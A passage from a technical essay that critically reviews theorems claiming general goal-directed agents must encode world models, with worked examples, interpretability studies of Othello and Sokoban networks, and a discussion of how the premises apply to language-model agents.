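Nayebi proves that a competent agent can't merge such histories in its memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation and leave the agent in the same memory state. The agent must then have the same probability of betting yes after both. If the right bet is yes after one history and no after the other, its two probabilities of being wrong add up to 1. When both tests have a margin of at least γ, its failure rate over the pair averages at least c/2.

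In the robot's case the margin is 0.4, so c/2 is 0.44. If the robot's failure rate averages 0.02 over many pairs of histories and tests, then at most 4.5% of those cases can combine a shared memory state with opposite bets at this margin. Wentworth's earlier result about memory required an exactly optimal regulator with no spare storage. Nayebi's theorem allows for imperfect agents that store extra information, but it establishes less about what they store. The robot has to distinguish the two floors, but its memory need not contain the figures 0.9 and 0.1.

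Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar theorem for agents that act to earn rewards instead of making bets. The agent acts in one of several environments, called domains, and isn't told which one. Suppose two domains share a state that every near-optimal agent is likely to pass through, and every action that is good there in one domain is bad in the other. If the agent performs close enough to optimally in both domains, its memory at that state must differ between the two.

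The theorem also gives a minimum for the difference. Suppose the agent always reaches the shared state, and a wrong action there loses at least 1 unit of reward, or 0.9 when discounted back to the start. If the agent falls short of the best possible total by at most 0.09 in each domain, it can take a wrong action there at most 10% of the time. Someone who read its memory at that state could then identify the domain correctly at least 90% of the time, if both domains were equally likely beforehand.

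Yamin and colleagues stress that an agent can tell domains apart without knowing their transition probabilities. They show that one can decode approximate probabilities from the agent's memory if the memory also contains enough information to predict the value of each action for a rich set of one-step goals. But the value of an action for such a goal is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The condition therefore assumes most of the predictive knowledge that the decoder recovers, and Yamin and colleagues don't derive the condition from the agent's performance on its ordinary goals.

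## How many tasks must the agent master, and how much must its model cover?

All these theorems assume that the agent is competent at some family of goals. The larger the family, the fewer agents qualify. Theorem 1 requires competence at every composite goal up to depth n, but its proof uses very few of them. Richens and colleagues point out that measuring one transition takes only about m either-or goals, one for each threshold from k = 0 to k = m − 1, where m is the number of attempts per goal. Nayebi notes that measuring every transition takes about m|A||S|² goals, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 20 states, 5 actions and ten attempts per goal, that is 20,000 goals.

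### Why the full class is so large

In the row of five positions, the agent has two actions, so there are ten state-action pairs. Each sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable pairs, and ten pairs form 1,024 different sets. Even without counting the choice between Now, Next and Eventually, there are 1,024², or about a million, sequences of two sub-goals. A composite goal can include or leave out each of these sequences, so there are about 2^1,048,576 composite goals of depth 2, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

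Cifuentes gives the number of composite goals of depth n as roughly 2 to the power 2^(n|S||A|), which grows doubly exponentially with depth. Many of these goals are the same task in different words. For example, "Now be in the kitchen, or Now be in the hall" means the same as "Now be in the kitchen or the hall". The number of distinct tasks is therefore smaller, but still far larger than anyone could test.

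Because the proof needs so few goals, it covers agents that are not general. Suppose an agent handles the 20,000 either-or goals well and fails at everything else. An observer could still recover every transition probability from its policy and use the resulting model to plan for any other goal, even though the agent itself couldn't achieve it. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient. But the theorem establishes nothing about an agent that is good at thousands of useful tasks and bad at either-or goals.

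There are few either-or goals, but each is very long when written in the formal language. With 50 attempts, one goal is a list of about 10¹⁵ sequences. Nayebi avoids the list by defining the goal as an event, such as "at most k of the first m attempts succeed". This works for an agent that can follow an instruction to count, but an agent that accepts only the original formal language still needs the list.

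### Goals with only two branches

Richens and colleagues used Algorithm 2, the simpler procedure, in their 20-state experiment. It gives the agent a choice between aiming for r successes in a row and s failures in a row. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the best chances of completing these sequences are p^r and (1 − p)^s. An optimal agent therefore aims for the successes only if p^r is at least (1 − p)^s.

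Cifuentes proves an error bound for essentially the same procedure:

1. Offer one success or one failure. If the agent prefers the success, p is at least one half, so swap successes and failures in the remaining steps and measure 1 − p instead.
2. Offer one success or m failures in a row. If the agent prefers the failures, p must be small, so estimate it as zero.
3. Otherwise, keep the row of failures at m and lengthen the row of successes until the agent prefers the failures. If r is the longest row of successes that it prefers, then log(1 − p)/log p is between r/m and (r + 1)/m.
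4. Find the values of p that fit this range, and choose an estimate among them.

Suppose p = 0.3 and m = 10. An optimal agent prefers one failure to one success, so p is at most one half. Ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.028, so the agent prefers one success (0.3) or two in a row (0.09) to ten failures, but not three in a row (0.027). Therefore log(1 − p)/log p is between 0.2 and 0.3, which puts p between 0.245 and 0.302. The either-or goals with ten attempts put p between about 0.26 and 0.36.

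Step 3 determines the ratio to within 1/m. Cifuentes shows that p changes by at most 2 log(m + 1) times as much as the ratio does, where log is the natural logarithm, so the error in p is at most 2 log(m + 1)/m. If step 2 gives an estimate of zero, the error is also of order log(m)/m.

The logarithm comes from rare transitions. With two-branch goals and 50 attempts, an optimal agent prefers the goal of 50 failures to the goal of a single success whenever p is below about 0.056, so the procedure estimates all such probabilities as zero. With either-or goals, the procedure fails to distinguish a transition from an impossible one only when p is below about 0.014. But two-branch goals are more precise when p is just under one half, where 50 attempts narrow p down to a range of width 0.004.

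Cifuentes extends the result to deterministic agents with a failure rate below 0.5. He thinks the restriction on the failure rate is probably unnecessary. The extension needs longer goals, of depth up to 6m + 1, but the error is still of order log(m)/m. For a fixed failure rate above zero, this rate is faster than Theorem 1's 1/√n. For an optimal agent, either-or goals already give an error of at most 1/m, so the two-branch goals don't improve the rate.

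Imperfect agents benefit because every extra success multiplies the chance of completing the row by p. Suppose p = 0.5 and δ = 0.4. The agent must achieve at least 60% of the best possible chance of success, but a row that is one success too long is only half as likely to be completed as the right one. The agent's switching point can therefore be off by less than one place, however long the rows are. In an either-or goal, by contrast, neighbouring thresholds have similar chances of success, and the number of thresholds at which the agent may choose wrongly grows in proportion to √m.

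### The price of long rows

As the 20-state experiment showed, long rows almost never succeed, so nobody could test an agent's competence at them by watching it. With p = 0.5 and 50 attempts, even the best agent gets 50 failures in a row only about once in 10¹⁵ tries. A robot that completed one try per second would take about 36 million years, on average, to succeed once. Rewards for success couldn't train the agent either, because it would almost never receive one.

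An agent could still choose the better branch if it had learned p in some other way. But it is hard to see how else it could become competent at such goals, so the theorem's assumption is close to its conclusion here.

Shorter rows of attempts succeed more often but estimate p less precisely. When p is just under one half, a row of ten attempts narrows p to a range of about 0.02, and the best agent succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. Halving that range requires a row of 20, which succeeds about once in a million tries. Long rows succeed more often when the transition is less likely. If p = 0.1, 50 failures in a row happen about once in 200 tries.

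Two-branch goals are much simpler to write down than either-or goals, and they reveal more about agents with a moderate failure rate. But the better branch of an either-or goal has at least a one-half chance of success, so one can find out whether an agent is good at such goals.

### Competence at one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues reduce the requirement in another way. They expect an agent's skill to be uneven and argue that no imperfect agent can keep a fixed failure rate on goals of every depth. A longer goal can require the agent to repeat a task that it sometimes fails, and each repetition puts the agent further behind the best possible one.

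The argument assumes the agent has no memory and treats each repetition of the goal as if it were the only one. It doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes a maximum depth.

Lu and colleagues therefore consider sets of goals that isolate one transition, meaning that the best chance of achieving each goal depends on the environment only through P(s'|s,a). The either-or goals and the two-branch goals both meet this condition. If an agent's failure rate is at most δ on the goals for one transition, its choices determine P(s'|s,a), whatever happens elsewhere. This result was already implicit in the original proof, which measures each transition separately. Lu and colleagues make it the main claim and add a procedure for deciding which transitions qualify.

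Their procedure, which they call certification, gives the agent m goals. In each, it chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1, for r from 0 to m − 1. Each choice puts a limit on p:

- if the agent aims for r successes, then p ≤ (r + 1)/(m + 1 − δ(m − r));
- if it aims for r + 1 successes, then p ≥ (r + 1)(1 − δ)/(m + 1 − δ(r + 1)).

The procedure keeps the tightest limits and certifies the transition if the true p lies between them. It estimates p as (r + 0.5)/(m + 1), where r is the first value at which the agent aims for the smaller number.

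Suppose p = 0.3, m = 10 and δ = 0.1. An optimal agent aims for the larger number at r = 0, 1 and 2 and for the smaller number from r = 3. The limits are 0.252 and 0.388, so the procedure certifies the transition and estimates p as 0.318. An agent that acts as if p were 0.5 would still aim for the larger number at r = 4. That would imply p is at least 0.429, so the procedure would reject the transition.

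Certification requires knowing p beforehand. Lu and colleagues suggest getting it from a simulator, past records or a targeted measurement. They intend the procedure as an audit, which compares the probability implied by the agent's choices with the one the auditor already has, and not as a way to discover an unknown environment. They leave certification from behaviour alone to future work.

Certification also doesn't show that the agent is competent. The procedure examines only the agent's opening actions, so it would certify an agent that always chose the right branch and then stood still. The limits on p follow from competence but don't imply it. The error bound on the estimate still holds, because it depends only on the agent's choices and the check against the true p.

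### How much of the model passes

In the 20-state experiment by Lu and colleagues, only a minority of transitions passed in most conditions. The agents had learned from random walks of 4,000 steps, and the test covered transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. These are some of the pass rates:

| Failure rate δ | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
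| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

The pass rate falls because more attempts and a smaller δ both narrow the limits on p, while the errors in the agent's model stay the same.

Luck could explain these rates. In 4,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 40 times on average. Its estimate of a probability of 0.2 is then typically wrong by about 0.06. With 400 attempts and δ = 0.01, the procedure passes only estimates within about 0.003 of the truth, and about 4% of the agent's estimates would be that close by chance. With 25 attempts, the figure is about 26%. The certified transitions may therefore be the ones that the random walk happened to sample representatively. The agent's model is accurate for those transitions, but this doesn't show that the agent had specialised in them.

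A second experiment, in a 100-state environment that Lu and colleagues describe as Atari-based, gave less favourable results. With δ = 0.01, the mean error rose from 0.028 with 10 attempts to 0.053 with 100, although their theorem predicts that it will fall. With 100 attempts, the theorem allows an error of at most 0.008 for a certified transition. Either the reported mean includes transitions that failed certification, or something went wrong in the experiment. They present these results as support for their claims and don't explain the discrepancy.

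Lu and colleagues also tested whether certified transitions are useful for planning. They built a maze of 625 cells and gave an agent a model learned from 30,000 random steps. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, which the researchers had placed at certified transitions. In the other, it had to fetch a pen and reach some paper, which they had placed at transitions that failed certification. The agent reliably reached the door, but in the pen task it kept walking into walls and got stuck in loops.

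This shows, unsurprisingly, that an agent plans better where its model is accurate. Since the researchers knew both the agent's model and the true probabilities, they could have found the accurate parts by comparing the two. Certification would be more useful for an agent whose model nobody can inspect, but the paper doesn't test one.

### When the observer wrongly assumes competence

Lu and colleagues also consider what goes wrong if an observer treats an incompetent agent as competent. Suppose the agent's failure rate is above γ on a set of goals, and the observer looks for an environment in which the same policy would have a failure rate of at most δ, with δ smaller than γ. Any such environment must differ from the real one. For goals settled within n steps, at least one action's outcome probabilities must be wrong by more than

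(γ − δ) × (best possible chance of success)/((2 − δ)n).

With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, n = 20 and a best possible chance of one half, this minimum is about 0.005, but the error could be much larger. There is a minimum because the policy would do nearly as badly in two environments if their transition probabilities were nearly the same.

Lu and colleagues also claim that one can always construct such an environment, but their proof assumes that one exists. For goals that mention only states, one does exist, because every policy is optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effect. But if the goal is "Now take action a" and the agent takes b, the agent fails in every environment. An observer might notice this failure without knowing the environment, but other failures could lead the observer to a false model in which the agent looks skilful.

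Nayebi also cites a 2026 paper by Harwood and colleagues among the later extensions that recover an explicit model of the environment. Like the work on certification, the paper covers only agents that see the true state.

### What the model leaves out about causes

If an agent is optimal at every composite goal, the model recovered from it gives the probability of each next state after each action. But a state often consists of several variables, and these probabilities don't necessarily determine how the variables affect one another within a single step.

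Richens and colleagues give the case of a state made up of two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y. Suppose X is whether a machine overheats and Y is whether a lamp on it lights up. After the action "run the machine", the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Machine hot | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Machine cool | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Perhaps the machine overheats 40% of the time and the heat usually triggers the lamp. Or perhaps the lamp comes on 42% of the time and usually makes the machine overheat. Both explanations produce the same table. An agent can plan for any composite goal using the table alone, so it can be good at achieving such goals without knowing which explanation is right.

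Suppose an engineer removes the bulb. If heat triggers the lamp, the machine still overheats 40% of the time. If the lamp causes the heat, the machine overheats only about 7% of the time, which is how often it was hot when the lamp was off. Suppose also that the agent wants to keep the machine cool and can run it slowly, which makes it overheat 20% of the time with or without a bulb. The agent should then run the machine slowly if heat triggers the lamp, but not if the lamp causes the heat. To act well once the bulb is gone, without further learning, the agent has to know which variable is the cause.

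Because Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem requires the agent to cope with changes of this kind, it recovers the causal links between variables. An agent that knows enough to handle all the altered environments also knows enough to handle new goals, but the X and Y example shows that knowing enough for new goals may not be enough for altered environments. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. This seems right for simultaneous variables, although the 2024 theorem, unlike the 2025 one, excludes agents whose actions change the environment they later act in.

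If the agent could remove the bulb itself, "remove the bulb, then run the machine" would be one of its options, and the recovered model would include the results. The causal questions we can answer with the model therefore depend on which actions the agent can take.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. The first concerns what to expect after observing something, the second what would follow from an intervention, and the third what would have happened if something had been different. Nayebi derives two corollaries about which of these questions one can answer with the recovered model.

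The first corollary extends the error bound to the effects of interventions. Suppose a factory records how often a machine overheats, but people tend to run it on cold days. If they ran it on randomly chosen days, it would overheat more often. This difference disappears if the state includes the weather and everything else that matters. Nayebi assumes that the transition probabilities differ from the true effects of intervening by at most ε. The bound on the recovered model's mean error then grows by at most ε when the model is used to estimate those effects. If ε is 0.03, a bound of 0.09 becomes 0.12. The corollary doesn't prove that the agent's knowledge is causal, since it assumes that choosing an action counts as an intervention and that the transition probabilities are close to the true effects.

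The second corollary is that even perfect knowledge of these effects isn't generally enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose the maintenance robot can use either of two tools, and each repairs the machine half the time. In one environment, a hidden fault determines whether the machine is repairable, so either both tools would work or neither would. In another, the machine has one of two faults, and each tool fixes a different one. The transition probabilities are the same in both environments.

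If the robot uses the first tool and succeeds, the other tool would certainly have worked too in the first environment and certainly would have failed in the second. No composite goal can test whether the robot knows this, because a goal concerns only what happens after the robot picks a tool. To work out what the other tool would have done, an observer would also have to know how the hidden causes connect the results of different actions. The exception is a deterministic environment, where each action has one fixed result in each state, so the recovered model already includes what the other tool would have done.

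## Does a model recovered from behaviour exist inside the agent?

The observer in the proof recovers transition probabilities from a policy, but many different mechanisms can produce the same policy, and some of them contain nothing that most people would call a model. Richens and colleagues accept this. They say they have proved that a world model is "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", such as planning. Their title suggests more. In the conference proceedings it states that general agents "need" world models, and in another version of the paper it states that they "contain" them.

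### A table of opening moves

Suppose a programmer builds an agent for the row of five positions, where a move to the right from the middle succeeds with probability p = 0.3. The programmer stores a table of first actions for the either-or goals with ten attempts. The first action is b for thresholds k = 0, 1 and 2, and a for k = 3 to 9. After its first action, the agent moves left and right at random until it has made ten attempts. As in the proof for partially observable environments, random movement is enough, so the agent is optimal at all ten goals. An observer who gave it these goals could conclude that p is between about 0.26 and 0.36. But the agent never predicts where a move will lead, and it can't use the table for any other goal.

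The same method works in larger environments. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 attempts, the table has 20,000 one-bit entries, or 2.5 kilobytes.

One reply is that the programmer could fill in the table reliably only by knowing roughly what p was, and a training process could do so only with enough data about that transition. Richens and colleagues make this point when they describe learning the policy as informationally equivalent to learning an accurate world model. This seems right, and it supports their claim that developers can't avoid the difficulty of learning an environment's dynamics. But it concerns what training requires, and leaves open what the trained agent does with the information.

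Another reply is that the table would be much larger than it needs to be. With 1,000 attempts, it would need two million entries, whereas storing the switching point for each transition would take only 2,000 numbers. Dividing each number by 1,000 gives the transition probability to within 0.001. So a compact version of the table is a list of transition probabilities, which is a world model in the theorem's sense. And no table could cover every composite goal, since even the row of five positions has about 2^1,048,576 of them at depth 2. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar argument about agents in general. Real systems have limited memory, so stored responses stop working when the situations are too varied, even though an infinite lookup table could imitate an agent perfectly.

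However, the theorem doesn't limit the agent's memory, and its proof uses only 20,000 goals, which fit easily in a table. A theorem that requires competence at fewer goals applies to more agents, but a table can also meet its requirement more easily.

An agent that handled the whole class of goals would have to use some compact rule. The rule could be a model combined with a planner, or a large set of heuristics that usually give the same answers. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two. Some researchers have looked for a theorem that would. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, another forum post, repeats an offer of $5,000 for a precise statement and proof of such a result, or for a disproof and a proof of a weaker version.

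Nayebi partly answers this question by deriving constraints on an agent's memory as well as its choices. One corollary covers two agents whose failure rates approach zero on the same tasks and whose memories make no distinctions that the tasks don't require. Both agents must sort their histories into the same groups, although they may label the groups differently. Another corollary implies that when tasks fall into separate blocks, the information in the agent's memory must be modular.

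These results rule out some arbitrary differences between agents, but the first assumes that memory contains nothing superfluous, and large neural networks have plenty of room for superfluous distinctions. The results also concern which histories the agent tells apart, and a table could tell them apart too. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

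### How much of the work the goals do

The table is enough because, as Cifuentes notes, the agent reasons only at the first step.

One could object that the theorem therefore comes close to assuming its conclusion, because being good at the proof's goals amounts to knowing whether p is above or below each of a series of thresholds. If someone could always tell whether a jar contained more than k sweets, for every k, we could work out the number of sweets from their answers. But being good at a different task, such as opening jars, wouldn't show that they knew how many sweets were inside.

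Many of the goals the theorem covers require no knowledge of the environment. An agent that picks actions at random will eventually achieve any goal made up entirely of Eventually sub-goals, such as "Eventually reach the kitchen, then Eventually switch on the dishwasher", so its failure rate on these goals is zero, however deep they are. The agent needs to know about its environment only when a sub-goal has to happen now or at the next step. Even then, a single Next goal requires the agent to rank its actions but not to know any probability, as the theorem on myopic agents showed.

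A defender of the theorem can correctly reply that its premise covers every composite goal up to depth n, so an agent that meets the premise can do far more than place bets. The either-or goals are just convenient for the observer to test. But the definition of general competence then includes skill at these bets, and we still need a reason to think that useful agents have this skill.

Useful agents have to weigh odds, as the maintenance robot does when it chooses between a repair and a search for an engineer. If it chooses well for many machines in many buildings, its choices reveal something about the odds in each case. But finding an engineer depends on dozens of transitions, so each choice constrains a combination of many probabilities. The either-or goals separate these probabilities, but Richens and colleagues don't identify a set of ordinary tasks that would do the same.

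A deadline would make the goals more realistic, but it would also make the agent's choices harder to interpret. In the row of five positions, a failed attempt leaves the agent in the middle, where it can try again at once, but after a success it has to travel back first. The branch that requires more successes therefore takes longer, and an agent with a deadline might avoid it for that reason. Its choice would then depend on the probabilities for the return trip as well as on p.

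This objection shows that the theorem is less surprising than its summary suggests, though it doesn't show any error in the proof. The knowledge that the observer extracts from the agent's behaviour is close to the knowledge the agent needs to achieve the goals used in the proof.

### Sensing and correcting

In his 1991 essay *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. An agent that can observe its surroundings at every step doesn't need to store a description of them, because it can act, sense the result and correct its course. For example, a robot that can see a door can reach it by continuing to steer towards it, without predicting exactly how far each turn of its wheels will take it. This view raises the question of whether general goal-directed agents need a model of their environment, and Richens and colleagues offer their theorem as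 a formal answer.

Much of the proof is consistent with Brooks's view. The agent returns to s by sensing and correcting, so it needs to know which actions might help but not how likely they are to work. The exception is the first action, which commits the agent to a branch before it has observed any results.

Suppose we change the rule so that a robot may try the transition as often as it likes before it commits to a branch by pressing one of two buttons, once. The robot knows nothing about p when it starts. It makes 100 practice attempts, counts the successes and chooses the branch that would be better if p equalled the fraction that succeeded.

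With p = 0.3, m = 10 and k = 3, the a-branch succeeds with probability 0.650 and the b-branch with probability 0.350. The a-branch is the better choice whenever p is below about 0.355, so the robot chooses it after 35 or fewer successes, which happens 88% of the time. Its overall chance of success is 0.615, a failure rate of about 5% relative to the 0.650 it would achieve by always choosing the a-branch. With 1,000 practice attempts, it would almost never choose the wrong branch.

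This robot follows the same policy of practising, counting and then choosing in every environment. An observer could learn nothing about p by examining the policy without letting the robot act. So if agents could practise before committing, low failure rates would no longer imply that the policy encodes the environment's dynamics.

By the time the robot presses the button, however, it has a count of successes, which gives it an estimate of p. It doesn't need a complete model in advance, but it has to build a model of this one transition because its success depends on p. This fits the theorems about memory, under which an agent has to tell apart histories that call for opposite choices.

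The theorem therefore applies to agents that are already competent when they receive a goal. Richens and colleagues call this zero-shot performance. They suggest that the risk of death might be one reason why an animal would have to get a task right the first time. But death is a state that the animal can't leave, and the theorem assumes that the environment has no such states, so it wouldn't apply to an animal that faces this risk.

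Richens and colleagues also accept that in some domains nobody can learn an accurate model in advance. Agents there will have to learn partly as they act, and how fast they can interact with the environment will limit them. This is a large concession to Brooks. Richens and colleagues state that there is no model-free path to general agents, but their proof covers agents whose generality doesn't depend on learning during the task, and an agent could also be general because it learns quickly.

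Learning during the task is not always practical, though. Reliably telling a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.51 takes tens of thousands of attempts, and a robot that needs a week of practice may be useless. Some opportunities come only once. The theorem's conclusion is most plausible for tasks like these, where the agent must commit early and mistakes do serious harm, and least plausible for tasks where the agent can look, try again and recover.

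### The world's probabilities or the agent's beliefs

An agent with false beliefs can make choices as orderly as a competent agent's. Suppose it believes that p is 0.5 when the true value is 0.3, and plans perfectly on that basis. With ten attempts, it switches branches at k = 5. An observer who assumed that the agent was optimal would conclude that p is between about 0.45 and 0.55. But at k = 4 the agent chooses a branch that succeeds 15% of the time over one that succeeds 85% of the time, which is a failure rate of 0.82 relative to the better branch.

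Richens and colleagues describe a variant of the theorem for recovering such beliefs. Let M be the agent's own model of the environment, and let P_M be the probability of an event according to M. Instead of assuming that the agent does nearly as well as possible in reality, they assume that for every goal up to depth n

P_M(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P_M(the best possible agent achieves it).

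The algorithm and the error bound stay the same, but the estimates now describe M. In the example, the switch at k = 5 correctly shows that the agent believes p is about 0.5. The failure rate δ now measures how far the agent's choices fall short of the best ones according to its own beliefs, for example because it plans carelessly, rather than how well the agent does in the world.

This requires much less consistency than Savage's axioms do, since the agent only has to pick an action for each goal, not rank all the alternatives. An observer can also partly check the assumption. Suppose an agent started with action a at every threshold, for every possible outcome of some action. If its choices were perfectly consistent with a model, that model would give each of the five positions a probability of at most 0.067 of being the next state. Those probabilities can't add up to 1, so no model is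 perfectly consistent with this agent's choices.

But the variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that one exists. Researchers have to look inside the agent to find out whether it has and uses an internal representation.

### Board positions in an Othello network

Researchers who look inside neural networks often use probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some feature of the world from the network's internal activity. In 2022, researchers used probes to recover board positions from the Othello network.

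Researchers follow up such findings with interventions, in which they alter the network's internal representation of a feature and check whether the network then behaves as if that feature of the world had changed. Without this step, they cannot rule out that the information is present in the network but has no effect on its behaviour.

To keep its representation of the board up to date, the Othello network had to account for how each move in the sequence changed the board. But it didn't necessarily represent what other moves would have done, whereas a one-step predictor would.

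Richens and colleagues point out that their algorithm, which queries the policy, works even when the developer keeps the network's weights private, and that researchers may have to retrain a probe if the network or its environment changes. They also argue that training a probe on labelled examples makes it unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. A powerful enough probe could compute the board position from a record of the moves, even if the network had no model of the board.

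They acknowledge that their own method has a corresponding weakness. An agent might know a great deal about its environment but plan so badly that its failure rate is close to 1. The theorem would then guarantee nothing, even though a probe might still find the knowledge.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a three-layer neural network, and each layer updated its internal state three times before every move. It learned by model-free training on 250 million moves.

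Earlier work had shown that agents of this type solve more puzzles if they get extra time to compute before moving. Planning could explain this, but so could learned heuristics. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. This definition doesn't require a separate world model.

The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe received only the network's activity at that square's position and had just 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes trained on the raw picture of the board did far worse. The network had therefore computed something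 about the agent's future moves that a simple classifier couldn't get directly from the board.

Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some puzzles, the network first represented a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded routes became better predictions of what it later did.

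The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added a pattern of activity meaning "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern meaning a direction to the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. They tested 200 puzzles with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box, and compared the results with those from random patterns of similar strength.

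| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's route. Some of these patterns evidently pushed the agent off the short route without representing anything in particular. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's patterns succeeded 81% of the time and random ones almost never did.

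Bush and colleagues also examined the agent every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. The agent started to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same stage as the probes started to work well.

This is good evidence that an agent trained without a model can form internal plans and act on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples where the network appears to detect a problem and change its route. The network's design may also have helped, since its internal layers have the same 8 × 8 layout as the board. The researchers report similar evidence for a different type of network in Sokoban and for a related agent in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan. They also mention a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing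 network.

The Sokoban study doesn't test the theorem. The agent has a single goal, and every action has a fixed result. Some moves are also irreversible, which violates the theorem's assumption that every state is reachable from every other. The researchers decoded what the agent was going to do and where the boxes would go as a result. This is narrower than a transition model, which would also cover what would happen if the agent did something else. The study does, however, provide evidence of a mechanism, which the theorem doesn't.

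### Are intervention tests circular?

Richens and colleagues argue that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. When researchers alter a game-playing network's representation of the board, they expect a network with a world model to choose moves that suit the altered board. But Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that responds well to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Assuming that the network will respond consistently to the alterations is therefore much the same as assuming that it already has a causal model.

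The warning is fair if researchers take consistent responses for granted, as when they use them to decide which pattern of activity counts as the representation of a piece. It applies less when they measure the responses, because the test can then fail. In the Sokoban study, it failed in nearly half the puzzles when the researchers altered the boxes' routes in the first layer. If a network responds correctly to a wide range of alterations, the 2024 theorem helps explain why this is evidence of a model. Bush and colleagues also altered the agent's plan rather than its representation of the world, so they were testing whether the agent carried out the new plan, which doesn't presuppose a causal model of the environment.

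### Where a probe might find the model

Richens and colleagues think their theorem supports the search for world models inside networks. A network's choices depend on its internal activity, so they reason that if the choices encode a world model, the activity must too. This is true of the network's activity across all its goals, but not necessarily of its activity while it pursues any one of them.

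To choose between the branches of a single either-or goal, a network only has to determine whether p is high enough to favour b. Its activity might represent only that answer, without a more precise estimate of p. In the example with ten attempts, the observer needed four such answers to find the switching point. The information that determines p could be stored permanently in the weights and spread across the network's responses to different goals. A researcher who probed the network while it worked on one goal might find only that it favoured a or b.

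## What does the result imply for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The software shows the model a description of the situation, the model writes a command, and the software carries it out and reports the result. Many such agents can also search the web, run code and keep notes between tasks.

There is some reason to expect language models to learn what actions lead to. They train by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, and Zhu points out that this can teach a model both which action people choose in a situation and what the action results in, depending on what the text describes next. Whether the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that language-model agents must have this knowledge depends on how far the agents meet its premises.

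### The premises, one by one

Suppose a coding agent works on a program with an unreliable test suite that passes with probability p = 0.3 on each run.

The theorem assumes finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its proof requires the agent to return to the same state many times. A computer has finitely many possible states, but its exact state almost never recurs because its clock advances and its log files grow. An observer therefore has to define states more coarsely, for example as "this version of the program is installed and no test is running". The transition probabilities are then well defined only if the omitted details, such as how full the disk is, don't affect the tests.

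Reachability fails more seriously, because an agent can't unsend an email or recover a deleted database that has no backup. None of the extensions removes this premise entirely. However, the proof measures one transition at a time, and the agent only needs to be able to return to the state where that transition starts. So even if some actions are irreversible, the proof can still work for running the test suite, which the agent can repeat, but not for emailing all the customers. The proof also sets no time limit, while language-model agents nearly always have a limit on how much text they can process, which acts as a deadline.

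The agent also doesn't see the true state. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that descriptions in text-based environments leave things out, such as what is inside a closed drawer. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) makes the same point about websites. The extensions to hidden states help here, since Cifuentes's version covers goals about true states and Nayebi's covers bets on future observations. Nayebi suggests that offering lotteries with known odds could suit frontier agents in open-ended settings, because an observer can apply this method after any history without assuming anything about how the environment evolves.

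Fixed dynamics are realistic only for short periods or in a sealed test environment. Website layouts change, other people edit the files an agent is using, and agents move between environments. In Zhu's formal description of a generalist agent, the dynamics stay fixed during one task but differ between environments, and the agent isn't told which environment it is in. A coding agent that has never seen a program can't know in advance how often its tests pass. It has to run them and count the passes, like the robot that practises before it commits to a branch, so its policy need not encode p. Yamin and colleagues' theorem covers agents that move between environments, but it shows only that the agent's memory must distinguish certain environments.

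The next premise is that the agent chooses without randomness. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Developers can make it always pick the most likely word, which makes the agent nearly deterministic. If the agent still chooses randomly, Cifuentes's bound applies when the failure rate is below 0.5, and Nayebi's applies to average failure rates. Fixing the random numbers in advance doesn't avoid these limits, because the resulting deterministic agent may fail much more often on some goals.

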